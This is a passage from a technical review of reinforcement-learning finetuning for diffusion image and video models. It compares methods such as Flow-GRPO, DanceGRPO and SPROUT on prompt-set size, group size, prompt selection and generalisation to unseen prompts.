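$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\tilde x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\frac{A}{\beta}\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c).$$

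The noisy image $\tilde x_t$ comes from a dataset, while $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$ come from the model's own trajectory. The dataset can contain real images or images generated in advance by the original model.

The usual KL penalty compares the finetuned model with the original on states that the finetuned model produces. As training moves those states away from the data the original model was trained on, the original model's predictions for them become unreliable. Ye and colleagues saw this in a run with a strong penalty, where noise textures appeared in the videos even though the measured divergence stayed stable.

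DDRL's theoretical optimum is the data distribution reweighted towards high rewards. This result depends on an exponential transformation of the reward that the practical algorithm leaves out, so it doesn't apply exactly to that algorithm, although the algorithm still favours high-reward outputs.

The experiments used about a million GPU-hours to finetune versions of the video model Cosmos2.5 with 2 and 14 billion parameters, on 256 and 1,024 H100 processors. The number of prompts was probably small by comparison. The main runs lasted 128 rounds with a batch size of 16, which makes about 2,000 prompts per run if the batch size counts prompts.

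Fifteen researchers compared videos without knowing which method had produced them, for a total of about 9,600 votes. These are the results for the smaller model on text-to-video generation, with a reward that averages visual quality, motion and match with the prompt:

| Method | Reward | DDRL's lead in votes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.408 | 22.9 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.408 | 6.7 |
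| DanceGRPO | 0.715 | 10.5 |
| DDRL | 0.604 | – |

DanceGRPO had the highest reward, but voters preferred DDRL. DDRL also led in every other comparison, across both model sizes, two rewards and two ways of prompting the model, though its smallest lead was only 3.1 points.

A test on still images used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with text accuracy as the reward and the original model's images as the dataset. DDRL raised accuracy from 0.566 to 0.823, slightly less than Flow-GRPO (0.845) and DanceGRPO (0.846). But voters preferred DDRL's images to Flow-GRPO's by 22.1 points and to DanceGRPO's by 53.0, because the other two models tended to simplify the picture and put large text in the middle. None of the models had trained on ImageReward, which barely changed with DDRL, from 1.13 to 1.14, but fell to 1.03 with Flow-GRPO and 0.80 with DanceGRPO.

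## What does a larger prompt set cost, and what does it buy?

A policy gradient method that computes its baseline within each group can train on a prompt list of any length. A longer list adds little compute, because most of the compute goes to generating images, scoring them and updating the model. If the number of images stays the same, adding 100,000 prompts only means that training uses each prompt less often.

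The benefit of a larger prompt set is harder to establish, because studies that use large sets rarely compare them with small ones. In the clearest comparison, four times as many prompts raised the GenEval score by only 0.014. Choosing prompts well may matter more, since one selection method reached the final score of ordinary training in less than half as many rounds.

### How often a run returns to a prompt

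In the table below, a visit means drawing a prompt once and generating a group of images for it. The last column is the number of visits divided by the number of prompts in the list.

| Run | Prompts in the list | Images per visit | Images in total | Visits per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRDP, animals | 45 | 16 | 51,200 | 71 |
| DDPO, HPDv2 | 107,515 | 1 | 512,000 | 4.8 |
| PRDP, HPDv2 | 107,515 | 8 | 512,000 | 0.6 |
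| PRDP, Pick-a-Pic | 37,523 | 8 | 512,000 | 1.7 |
| Pinterest, ImageReward | 1.5 million | not reported | about 2 million | 0.09 to 1.4 |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX, 300 rounds | over 10,000 | 12 | 115,200 | under 1 |
| Flow-GRPO, text rendering | 20,000 | 24 | not reported | unknown |

Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of images per visit in the Pinterest run, so the range for that run allows for one to 16. Liu and colleagues report the group size for Flow-GRPO but not the number of groups per round.

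Most of the runs with long lists therefore went through them at most about once, and making the list even longer would change very little. PRDP's large run made 64,000 visits, so it could use at most 64,000 different prompts, whether the list held 100,000 or ten million. A figure such as "1.5 million prompts" is the size of the pool a run draws from, and the run may use only a small part of it.

A larger prompt set costs more if each prompt has to be prepared for scoring. *Lens* (Chen, Wei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to write ten checks for each of 8,406 prompts, then uses a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score the images against them. But training needs about 207,000 scored images, so preparing the prompts is probably a small part of the total cost.

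### Many prompts or many images of each?

A round of $M$ images can cover $M/B$ prompts with $B$ images each. A larger $B$ gives a better baseline for each prompt but leaves room for fewer prompts.

A simple model shows how to balance the two. Each group produces an estimate of the gradient, and these estimates differ for two reasons:

- Different prompts call for different changes to the weights. Let $V_{\text{between}}$ be the variance of the prompts' true gradients.
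- The images of a prompt are a random sample. Let $V_{\text{within}}$ be the variance of one image's contribution if the program knew the prompt's true average score.

When the baseline comes from the other $B-1$ images, the noise in one image's contribution grows by a factor of $B/(B-1)$. Averaging over $B$ images then leaves a variance of about $V_{\text{within}}/(B-1)$ per group. The round averages over $M/B$ groups, so the variance of its gradient is approximately

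$$\frac{B}{M}\left[V_{\text{between}}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{B-1}\right]=\frac1M\left[B\,V_{\text{between}}+\frac{B}{B-1}\,V_{\text{within}}\right].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $B$ to zero gives

$$B=1+\sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}}} .$$

If $V_{\text{within}}$ is 49 times $V_{\text{between}}$, the best group size is 8. Other sizes compare as follows:

| Images per prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 64 |
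|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance relative to the best | 1.56 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.78 |

The exact group size matters little between 4 and 16. Very small groups waste images because their baselines are poor, and very large ones use too many images on too few prompts. Flow-GRPO's group size of 24 would be optimal at a ratio of 529.

The ratio of 49 is illustrative, since none of the studies in the accounting table reports these two variances. They are variances of gradients, so they can't be inferred from the spread of scores that caused problems for a shared baseline. A team could estimate them before training by generating two separate groups of images for each of a few hundred prompts. Once the average gradient over all prompts is subtracted, whatever the two groups' gradients still have in common reflects real differences between prompts.

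The model also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is unreliable in small groups. With two images, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the difference in score.
- Hard prompts with a pass-or-fail reward favour larger groups, which are more likely to contain a success.
- The formula assumes that prompts come from a very long list. With only 45 prompts, the model soon returns to all of them, and much of the variance between prompts averages out over a few rounds.
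- A precise gradient for the training prompts doesn't guarantee good images for other prompts.

#### Unequal groups

Prompts need not all get the same number of images. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports that SuperFlow generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary a lot and fewer for the rest. It outperformed Flow-GRPO by 1.7% to 16.0%, depending on the measure, with 5.4% to 56.3% of the training steps. But SuperFlow also estimates a separate advantage for each denoising step, so varying the number of images may account for only part of the gain.

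Xue and colleagues tried generating more images than they trained on. For each prompt, Stable Diffusion made 16, 64 or 256 images, and DanceGRPO trained on the eight best and the eight worst. The reward rose faster per training step with larger pools. But 256 images take 16 times as long to generate as 16, and they leave the technique as an option because it uses samples less efficiently. The result doesn't show that using fewer prompts, with more images for each, works better when the total number of images is fixed.

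### More prompts, more variety or more training?

A run on a longer list may do better because it has more prompts, because those prompts cover more kinds of content, or because the run lasts longer. The number of prompts is a poor guide to variety. The million prompts in the Pinterest object-detection run combine only 450 objects, and all 20,000 of Flow-GRPO's text-rendering prompts describe a sign. The *Lens* list has only 8,406 prompts but is more varied, because each has a different subject, drawn from categories such as people, food, plants and graphic design.

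PRDP's two HPSv2 runs show how hard it is to separate these factors. The large run used more prompts, more varied prompts and more images than the small one, and it also used a different group size and number of updates per round. Deng and colleagues tested the model from the small run only on the 45 animal prompts. Their results therefore show that PRDP can train on a large prompt set, but not how much the larger set helped. A useful control would have kept the large run's total of 512,000 images and its unseen test prompts, but trained on, say, 1,000 varied prompts.

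#### The *Lens* experiment

Chen and colleagues finetuned their own 3.8-billion-parameter generator with DiffusionNFT on the full prompt list, half of it, and a quarter of it. Every run used the same amount of training, 180 steps with 48 prompts per step and 24 images per prompt.

| Training prompts | Visits per prompt | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the list (about 2,100) | 4.1 | 0.916 |
| Half of the list (about 4,200) | 2.1 | 0.920 |
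| Full list (8,406) | 1.0 | 0.930 |

Using the full list instead of a quarter of it reduced the error by about a sixth, from 8.4% to 7.0%. That would be a worthwhile gain, since the extra prompts require few resources, but it may be partly due to chance. If the evaluation used four images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and the difference between the two scores is less than twice its standard error. Results would also vary between training runs, and Chen and colleagues show only one result for each list.

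If each step drew its prompts independently, the run on the full list would have used about 5,400 different prompts and the run on a quarter of it about 2,070. The actual difference in prompts would therefore also have been smaller than fourfold.

The experiment can't separate the effect of more prompts from the effect of more varied subjects, because each prompt has its own subject. A further test could bring the quarter list up to full length by adding three rewordings of each prompt. If that did as well as the full list, new subjects would not be the reason for the gain. GenEval may also understate the value of variety, since it tests only objects, counts, colours and positions.

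In the same paper, Chen and colleagues tested variety more directly by removing the prompts that ask for written text and training for the same 180 steps. The average score on CVTG, a benchmark for pictures with several pieces of text, was 0.832 without these prompts and 0.869 with them. On the text part of another benchmark, OneIG, the score was 0.946 without them and 0.960 with them. Including prompts that require a skill evidently helps with that skill, although the differences are modest.

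A narrow skill may not need a long list at all, as one experiment improved counting with only 160 distinct prompts.

No one appears to have published a scaling law that predicts the final score from the number of prompts, and the three *Lens* results are too few to suggest one. The second doubling of the prompt set helped more than the first, which is the opposite of the usual diminishing returns and could easily be noise.

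### Choosing prompts that teach something

Since images are the main cost, a run can also save money by choosing prompts from which the model is likely to learn. The simplest way is to set the mixture by hand. Liu and colleagues gave Flow-GRPO more GenEval prompts of the kinds that the original model found hard:

| Category | Share of training prompts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
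| Position | 41% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 29% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours of two objects | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Colour of one object | 6% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Two objects | 6% | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Single object | 0% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The low share of two-object prompts caused no visible harm, probably because the position prompts also require two objects. Liu and colleagues did not compare this mixture with an even one, so its contribution to the final score is unknown.

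#### Groups with equal rewards

A more precise approach is to avoid groups in which all images earn the same reward, since their advantages are all zero. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) describes several ways to do this, most of them developed for language models. DAPO leaves prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong out of the update, but only after generating and scoring those answers. In *SPROUT*'s image experiments, generation and scoring took about 56% of the time in a training round, so discarding a group afterwards can save at most the other 44% of the time spent on it.

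Saving the rest requires predicting which prompts will be useful. LILO draws a few answers for each candidate prompt and estimates $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. This value peaks at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to 0.0475 at a success rate of 5% or 95%. For images, AdaGRPO generates one test image per candidate and picks the candidate whose reward is closest to a moving average of recent rewards. Both methods generate samples for prompts they then reject.

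GRESO and CGPO avoid this by relying on past results. GRESO, a language-model method, skips prompts that have repeatedly produced equal rewards. CGPO, which works on images, favours prompts whose rewards have varied a lot. But a prompt's history helps little when most prompts appear at most once. DDPO's running averages had the same problem on long prompt lists.

#### Predicting usefulness from the text

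SPROUT gets around the lack of history by learning from similar prompts. A round goes as follows:

1. The generator trains on groups of images for eight prompts. For each group, the program records the size of the gradient that the group produced.
2. A separate model, which sees only the text of a prompt, learns to predict this size from all the records so far.
3. It makes a prediction for every prompt in the pool, including those that have never come up. The program converts the predictions into probabilities, with a minimum so that no prompt is excluded entirely.
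4. The program goes through the pool in random order and accepts each prompt with its probability until it has eight for the next round.

The random choice keeps the batch varied. Taking the eight highest predictions instead would concentrate training on a narrow range of prompts.

Hu and colleagues use the size of the gradient instead of the spread of the rewards because dividing by the standard deviation removes that spread from the advantages. Gradient size measures how strongly a group changes the model, and the program already computes the gradient during training.

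The SPROUT experiments finetuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GenEval as the reward, using direct group preference optimisation (DGPO), which lowers the model's denoising error on above-average images relative to below-average ones. SPROUT reached the best score of uniform random selection in 44% as many rounds, a reduction by a factor of 2.27. The factor was 2.30 on DPG-Bench and 2.65 on T2I-CompBench++, two benchmarks not used in training. These figures come from curves averaged over three runs. SPROUT also scored higher than CGPO at every evaluation on all three benchmarks, and its advantage persisted under four reward models not used in training.

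Because SPROUT generates no extra images, saving rounds also saves images. The saving is larger than any the *Lens* experiment suggests for a longer prompt list, but the two experiments used different generators and training methods, and GenEval may be an especially favourable case. Its rewards come from simple rules, so groups of images with equal rewards are probably common. PickScore almost always gives images different scores, so there are fewer of these useless groups to avoid.

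A large gradient is also not always useful, because the illusory advantages from tiny score differences can produce large gradients too. With a preference model as the reward, the selection might therefore favour the wrong prompts.

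## Which gains reach prompts the model never trained on?

Users write prompts the model never trained on, so a finetuned model is useful only if its gains carry over to them. The gains usually carry over to prompts that resemble the training prompts, even if they name new objects. On longer and more complex prompts, some scores rise, others stay flat and a few fall.

It also matters whether the model has become reliable at something it used to manage once in every few attempts, or can now do something it hardly ever managed before. A November 2026 study of Flow-GRPO found mostly the first kind of gain, with spatial relations as the main exception.

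### Four kinds of unseen prompt

The word "unseen" covers tests of very different difficulty:

- New prompts from the same distribution. PRDP's test on the HPDv2 benchmark was of this kind, as were the Pinterest team's on held-out DiffusionDB prompts and Flow-GRPO's on GenEval.
- New objects in a familiar template. DDPO was tested on new animals, and the Pinterest model on pairs of 82 held-out objects.
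- Prompts from another dataset. Examples are PRDP on Pick-a-Pic, the Pinterest model on PartiPrompts, and Flow-GRPO on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of object attributes and relations.
- Longer or more complex requests, such as a paragraph describing a whole scene. The most direct tests of this kind date from 2026.

Whether a benchmark tests a model on new kinds of prompts depends on what the model trained on. DPG-Bench consists of long, detailed descriptions, so it is a hard test for a model trained on short templates. But *ReasonGen-R1* (2025), a paper on a different type of image generator, used 5,000 training prompts that GPT-4.1 had written to match DPG-Bench in length and style, so its model had already trained on prompts like the benchmark's.

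### An early comparison of methods

In 2023, Prabhudesai and colleagues finetuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with reward-weighted regression, DDPO and their own AlignProp, which uses the reward's gradient, and compared them on separate training and test prompts. One experiment used the aesthetic score as the reward, with test prompts naming animals that were not in the training set. The other used HPSv2 as the reward and randomly split the 3,200 HPDv2 benchmark prompts, with 600 of each style for training and 200 for testing.

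| Prompts | Original model | Reward-weighted regression | DDPO | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, training | 5.73 | 6.21 | 7.18 | 8.94 |
| Animals, new | 5.64 | 6.04 | 6.82 | 8.71 |
| HPDv2, training | 2.74 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| HPDv2, new | 2.86 | 2.91 | 2.93 | 3.32 |

On new animals, AlignProp kept 96% of its training gain and DDPO kept 81%. On new HPDv2 prompts, AlignProp kept 82% and DDPO kept only about half. These gains are more informative than the raw scores, because every method scored higher on the new HPDv2 prompts than on the training prompts only because the original model already did.

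DDPO's lower share on HPDv2 is imprecise because its training gain was only 0.13 after 100 epochs, the same number every method received. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that using the reward's gradient makes a method's gains less likely to carry over to new prompts. As in PRDP's tests, all the scores come from the reward used in training.

### Measuring what the original model could already do

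A model's average score can rise either because the model has become more reliable or because it has learned something new. To distinguish these cases, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, used pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ images generated from a prompt is correct.

To estimate it, a program generates $n$ images, counts the $m$ correct ones and computes

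$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} .$$

The fraction is the share of $k$-image selections that contain no correct image. If 2 of 32 images are correct, pass@8 is 44%. Substituting the observed success rate of 2/32 for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^8$ would give 40%, and this estimate is too low on average.

pass@k also describes a practical alternative to finetuning, called best-of-$k$ selection. The original model generates $k$ images, a judge picks the best, and the user sees only that one. If the judge is the program that would have supplied the training reward, selection succeeds whenever at least one image passes. It costs $k$ images and $k$ reward queries for every request, whereas finetuning is paid for once.

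Zhang and Liu compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the published Flow-GRPO model trained on GenEval. They tested both models on GenEval's own list of 553 prompts, none of which were among the 33,199 prompts used to train Flow-GRPO. Both models generated 32 images per prompt from the same 32 samples of starting noise, with a deterministic sampler.

The average success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.91 under a strict rule that counts an image as correct only if GenEval's detector finds exactly the requested number of each object and every other condition holds. Under the official rule, which also accepts extra objects, it rose from 0.64 to 0.94.

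| Skill | Original: pass@1 | Original: pass@32 | Flow-GRPO: pass@1 | Flow-GRPO: pass@32 | Original samples needed to match one Flow-GRPO sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 128 |
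| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 |

#### Four skills became more reliable

For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, one image from the finetuned model satisfies the prompt about as often as the best of 4 to 10 images from the original, so selecting among that many images could have achieved the same gain. Finetuning barely changed pass@32. Zhang and Liu call this combination sharpening. But the original model could already solve 347 of these 353 prompts within 32 attempts, which left at most six new ones for finetuning to solve, so the result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning doing more than selection on these skills.

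Counting prompts made up 29% of the training samples, but only 160 of them were distinct because the template allows few combinations. Success on held-out counting prompts still rose from 55% to 94%. Success on single-object prompts also improved, even though the training set had none, so that gain came entirely from training on other skills.

#### Spatial relations were different

Finetuning raised the success rate on prompts such as "a cup left of an umbrella" from 16% to 94%. Zhang and Liu drew 128 images per prompt from the original model, and its pass@128 was only 0.89. Even a perfect choice among those 128 images succeeded less often than a single image from the finetuned model, a result they call "unlocking".

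The original model failed all 32 attempts on each of 31 of the 100 relation prompts. The finetuned model solved those 31 with an average success rate of 93%. On the eleven hardest, which the original model never solved in 128 attempts, the finetuned model averaged 92%.

The original model's main problem was layout. Across the 31 prompts, it drew both objects in 1,114 images but arranged them as requested in only 56 (5%). For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie. When the finetuned model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

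Zhang and Liu give most weight to a different comparison, of how success after training varies with the original model's success rate. On spatial-relation prompts, the success rate after training was above 90% whether the original model had never solved the prompt or had solved it once or a dozen times in 32 attempts. On the other skills, the rate after training rose with the original rate, from 31% for prompts the original model never solved to 97% for those it solved more than half the time. This contrast may partly reflect harder prompts, because of the 16 prompts outside spatial relations that the original model never solved, ten are about attribute binding and four are about colours.

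#### Attribute binding and text rendering were mixed

Attribute binding means giving each object its own colour, as in "a purple suitcase and an orange pizza". Taking the best of eight samples from the original model works as well as taking one sample from the finetuned model, but finetuning also raised pass@32 from 0.90 to 0.98. Nine of the ten previously unsolved prompts now succeed at least once in 32 attempts, though their average success rate is only 24%, far below that of the relation prompts. Most of the apparent gain on these prompts disappears under the official rule, which allows extra objects, because six of the ten had failed only on extra objects.

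Zhang and Liu also tested the Flow-GRPO model trained on text rendering, using 200 held-out prompts. An image passed only if the text reader found the exact words requested. Finetuning raised the single-attempt success rate from 19% to 64%, which the original model needs 12 attempts per prompt to reach. The share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 79% to 97%, with the largest increase for long strings, from 71% to 97%. The finetuned model rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the original model never rendered, but neither model could write "Mitochondria Powerhouse".

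#### How much selection would have recovered

Spatial relations account for 35% of the total GenEval gain. Choosing the best of eight images from the original model would recover 41% of the improvement on spatial relations and 90% of the improvement on the other five skills combined. In 2023, Lee and colleagues similarly found that selecting the best images did nearly as well as one round of finetuning.

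Over the whole benchmark, the original model needs 31 samples to match one from the finetuned model, but this average is not representative of any of the six skills. A team that saw only the average might finetune for skills where selecting the best of several samples from the original model would be enough, or rely on selection for relations, where it does not work well.

### Why one run would have both effects

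In Zhang and Liu's explanation, Flow-GRPO compares a group of images generated from the same prompt, so it can learn only from the ways those images differ. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, 79% of groups of 24 images contain no success.

An image with both objects in the wrong arrangement earns a reward of 0.75, and one with an object missing earns less. The model can therefore still learn to draw both objects from a group of images with no correct arrangement, but it cannot learn where to put them. The model also cannot search more widely when every attempt fails, because the sampler's noise level is fixed and the network controls only the mean of each step.

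Other prompts can supply the missing signal, since all prompts share the same weights. Suppose the program makes a small update of size $\eta$ on prompt $a$. For a second prompt $b$, the log-probability of any given trajectory $\bar x$ then changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(a)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\bar x\mid b),$$

where $J(a)$ is the training objective for $a$. If the model fails on both prompts for the same reason, such as ignoring the word "left", the two gradients should point in similar directions, and a success on one prompt makes success on the other more likely. Black and colleagues had suggested much the same for DDPO's dolphin on a bicycle.

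Unlocking would then require a weakness that many prompts share, some successes to learn from, and enough of those prompts in the training mix. Spatial relations meet all three conditions. Prompts about them made up 41% of Flow-GRPO's training samples and 62% of its distinct prompts.

A failure specific to one word should be harder to fix. For "a purple bear", both the original and finetuned models draw a purple toy, which the detector labels a teddy bear. Training on other prompts doesn't change this interpretation, and the KL penalty discourages changing it. A version trained without the penalty drew an animal that passed all 32 times, but it did at least 10 percentage points worse than the original model on ten other prompts.

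Two further measurements fit the account. Images of the same prompt became about a third more alike, as expected if training steers many noise samples towards a few successful pictures. This held even when Zhang and Liu compared only correct images, so the removal of varied failures does not fully explain it. They also scaled the weight changes from finetuning by factors between 0 and 1. At half strength, relation prompts already had a pass@16 of 0.96 but a pass@1 of only 0.59, so as the factor increased, the model became able to solve these prompts before it solved them reliably.

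The explanation remains a hypothesis, because Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients of different prompts align. Of the skills in the published model, relations also had the largest share of the training data and the most room for improvement, and either could have contributed to the contrast.

### New objects improve later than practised ones

To see what happens during training, Zhang and Liu ran Flow-GRPO on a single graphics processor, with groups of eight images per prompt. They removed 20 of GenEval's 80 object classes from the training prompts. A first run covered all skills and generated 14,000 images. It raised success on official prompts outside its training set from 51% to 56%, and on prompts with the held-out objects from 46% to 53%. On every skill, two samples from the original model were enough to match the improvement, and the previously unsolved prompts remained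 almost entirely unsolved. Early training had only sharpened the model, but the sharpening extended to the held-out objects.

A second run trained only on spatial relations and continued to 95,000 images:

| Images generated | pass@1, both objects practised | pass@1, both objects held out | Unsolved prompts, both objects practised | Unsolved prompts, at least one held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
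| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

The last two columns give the average success rate on prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts. There are 13 such prompts with two practised objects and 33 with at least one held-out object.

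At first both groups of prompts improved equally. After 44,000 images the model began to solve previously unsolved prompts, mainly those whose objects it had trained on. At least with this little training, the model seems to learn to place particular objects and then slowly extend that skill to others, rather than learn the meaning of "left of" once and apply it to everything.

Training on the exact prompt made no measurable difference. Of the 59 test prompts with two practised objects, 50 were in the training set and nine were not. Both groups reached 53% after 78,000 images. Adding rewordings or repeats of the same prompts may therefore matter less than covering more objects.

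These runs are small, with one random seed each, and they stopped before the outcome was clear. The final 17,000 images brought almost no progress for either group. Longer training probably closes much of the gap. Liu and colleagues had also trained Flow-GRPO on 60 object classes and tested it on the other 20:

| Test with objects or numbers not in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All skills, new objects | 0.64 | 0.90 |
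| Spatial relations, new objects | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Counting, new objects | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Drawing 5 or 6 objects after training on 2 to 4 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

After finetuning, the model usually drew relations between new objects correctly, which it had rarely done before. Its score of 0.84 is still below the 0.99 that the main Flow-GRPO model reached on the official prompts after training on all 80 classes. The model did worse with larger numbers, drawing the right number of objects less than half the time when the prompt asked for five or six.

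The result also holds for a different type of generator. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) adapts the method to FUDOKI, a flow model that uses discrete tokens instead of continuous values. Training on 60 classes raised FUDOKI's score on the other 20 from 0.56 to 0.77, and every skill improved.

### The examiner was also the trainer

Zhang and Liu studied one base model and one algorithm, and they used the same detector to supply the training reward and to judge the test images. No people rated the images. The comparison between training and selection is fair in that both use the same detector, but it doesn't show how either would do with a better judge.

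The detector makes mistakes. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on controlling image generation without retraining, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 images that GenEval's judge had rejected, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. GPT-5.5 can be wrong too, and these images came from another method, but so large a disagreement makes individual rejections hard to trust. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem as benchmark drift, in which a fixed judge becomes less reliable on images from newer generators.

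Some of the "unsolved" prompts are therefore detector failures. When Zhang and Liu rescored the purple bears as teddy bears, all of them passed. Such errors are less likely to explain the results on relations, because the detector recognised both objects in those 1,114 images but found most of them in the wrong place.

### Longer and more complex requests

GenEval prompts name at most two kinds of object. GenEval2, a benchmark Kamath and colleagues designed to replace GenEval, combines more objects, attributes, counts and relations in one prompt. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) used GenEval2's 800 prompts to test versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval. A vision-language model checked each part of the prompt separately, and the image's score was the geometric mean of the results, so one missing element lowered it sharply.

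Wang and Ying generated 128 images per prompt and estimated the expected score of the best of $N$. The finetuned model also got $N$ attempts, unlike in the comparison by Zhang and Liu.

| Model | GenEval | GenEval2, one image | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.180 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 0.235 | 0.441 | 0.566 | 0.666 |
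| GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 0.240 | 0.428 | 0.545 | 0.644 |
| Original, without guidance | 0.23 | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.481 | 0.606 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.95 | 0.183 | 0.358 | 0.468 | 0.561 |
| AWM | 0.90 | 0.204 | 0.383 | 0.491 | 0.581 |

Models with near-perfect GenEval scores made only small gains here. Flow-GRPO raised the one-image score from 0.180 to 0.235. DiffusionNFT scored much higher than the original model without guidance, but barely higher than the original model with guidance (0.183 compared with 0.180), which is how most people use it. Its remaining advantage is that generating images without guidance takes less compute.

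With enough attempts, the original models overtook every finetuned one. On the simplest GenEval2 prompts, with three or four elements, finetuning clearly improved the first image, but the advantage shrank with more attempts. On prompts with nine or ten elements, the first image barely improved, and all four finetuned models were worse than their originals at 128 attempts.

The reversal on GenEval2 also appeared when a different vision-language model did the scoring, and when one model selected the images and another graded them. On ConceptMix, another benchmark of complex prompts, Flow-GRPO likewise raised the one-image score from 0.411 to 0.455 but lowered the best-of-128 score from 0.854 to 0.823.

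#### What happens to the rare good images

The reversal is possible because a larger $N$ puts more weight on a prompt's best images. Let $Q(u)$ be the score below which a fraction $u$ of the images fall. The expected score of the best of $N$ is

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du .$$

The expected score of the best of $N$ images weights all images equally when $N=1$, but puts half of the weight on the best 0.5% when $N=128$. Finetuning raised the scores of typical images and lowered those of the very best, so it helped users who generate one picture but hurt those who pick the best of a hundred.

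This does not contradict the results on spatial relations, because those prompts describe two objects in a layout that Flow-GRPO had trained on thousands of times. An image for a ten-element prompt has to get many things right at once, and when training makes the images more alike, it can remove the unusual ones that succeed.

Wang and Ying reduce the problem by changing the advantage. Their method, QUPO, rewards each image according to how much it raises the expected best score of a subset of its group, for subsets of 1 to 16 images. It reached 0.229 on GenEval2 with one image and 0.700 with the best of 128, both above the original model's scores. The tradeoff was a lower GenEval score (0.88).

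Other rewards transferred differently. Models trained on text rendering stayed ahead on TextInVision, where the requested text is about twice as long as in training, but their lead shrank as $N$ grew. Models trained on PickScore kept a steady lead on PartiPrompts when scored by HPSv2. This suggests that a preferred look carries over to new prompts more easily than the ability to compose a complicated scene, although PickScore and HPSv2 are similar models and may share errors.

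#### T2I-CompBench++ and DPG-Bench

Liu and colleagues also tested their GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a model trained with GRPO on a mixture of GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore. Both models started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Category | Original | GenEval reward (Liu and colleagues) | Mixed rewards (Fang and colleagues) |
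|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | 0.797 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.580 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | 0.739 |
| Position in the picture plane | 0.285 | 0.545 | – |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 | 0.368 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 | 0.639 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 | 0.313 |
| Complex prompts | 0.380 | – | 0.368 |

The GenEval-trained model improved most on position, the skill it had trained on most. Texture, which GenEval does not test, fell slightly, and non-spatial relations such as "holding" hardly changed. Liu and colleagues describe the benchmark's objects and relations as substantially different from their training data. *dFlowGRPO*, which found a similar pattern of gains, attributes them partly to some categories being similar to GenEval prompts. The results fit *dFlowGRPO*'s explanation better.

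With mixed rewards, the score on complex prompts fell from 0.380 to 0.368, and the depth and colour scores also fell slightly. These losses are small enough to be noise. Fang and colleagues found a much clearer loss when PickScore was the only reward. PickScore rose, but the GenEval score, which measures how well images match their prompts, fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

Training on short templates helped even less with long descriptions. FUDOKI's DPG-Bench score was 77.95 before training on GenEval and 77.86 afterwards. Training on PickScore raised it slightly, to 78.77. According to the *dFlowGRPO* paper, the scores probably changed little because DPG-Bench prompts are longer and more complex than those in either training set.

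But reinforcement learning can improve results on long prompts. *PromptEcho* (2026) takes its reward from a vision-language model instead of a detector. It raised the DPG-Bench score of the generator Z-Image from 86.90 to 87.92. On TIIFBench, the gain was 3.6 percentage points with the short versions of the prompts and 5.8 with the long versions. The paper notes that its training data differed considerably from the benchmarks, but the training prompts were not necessarily simpler.

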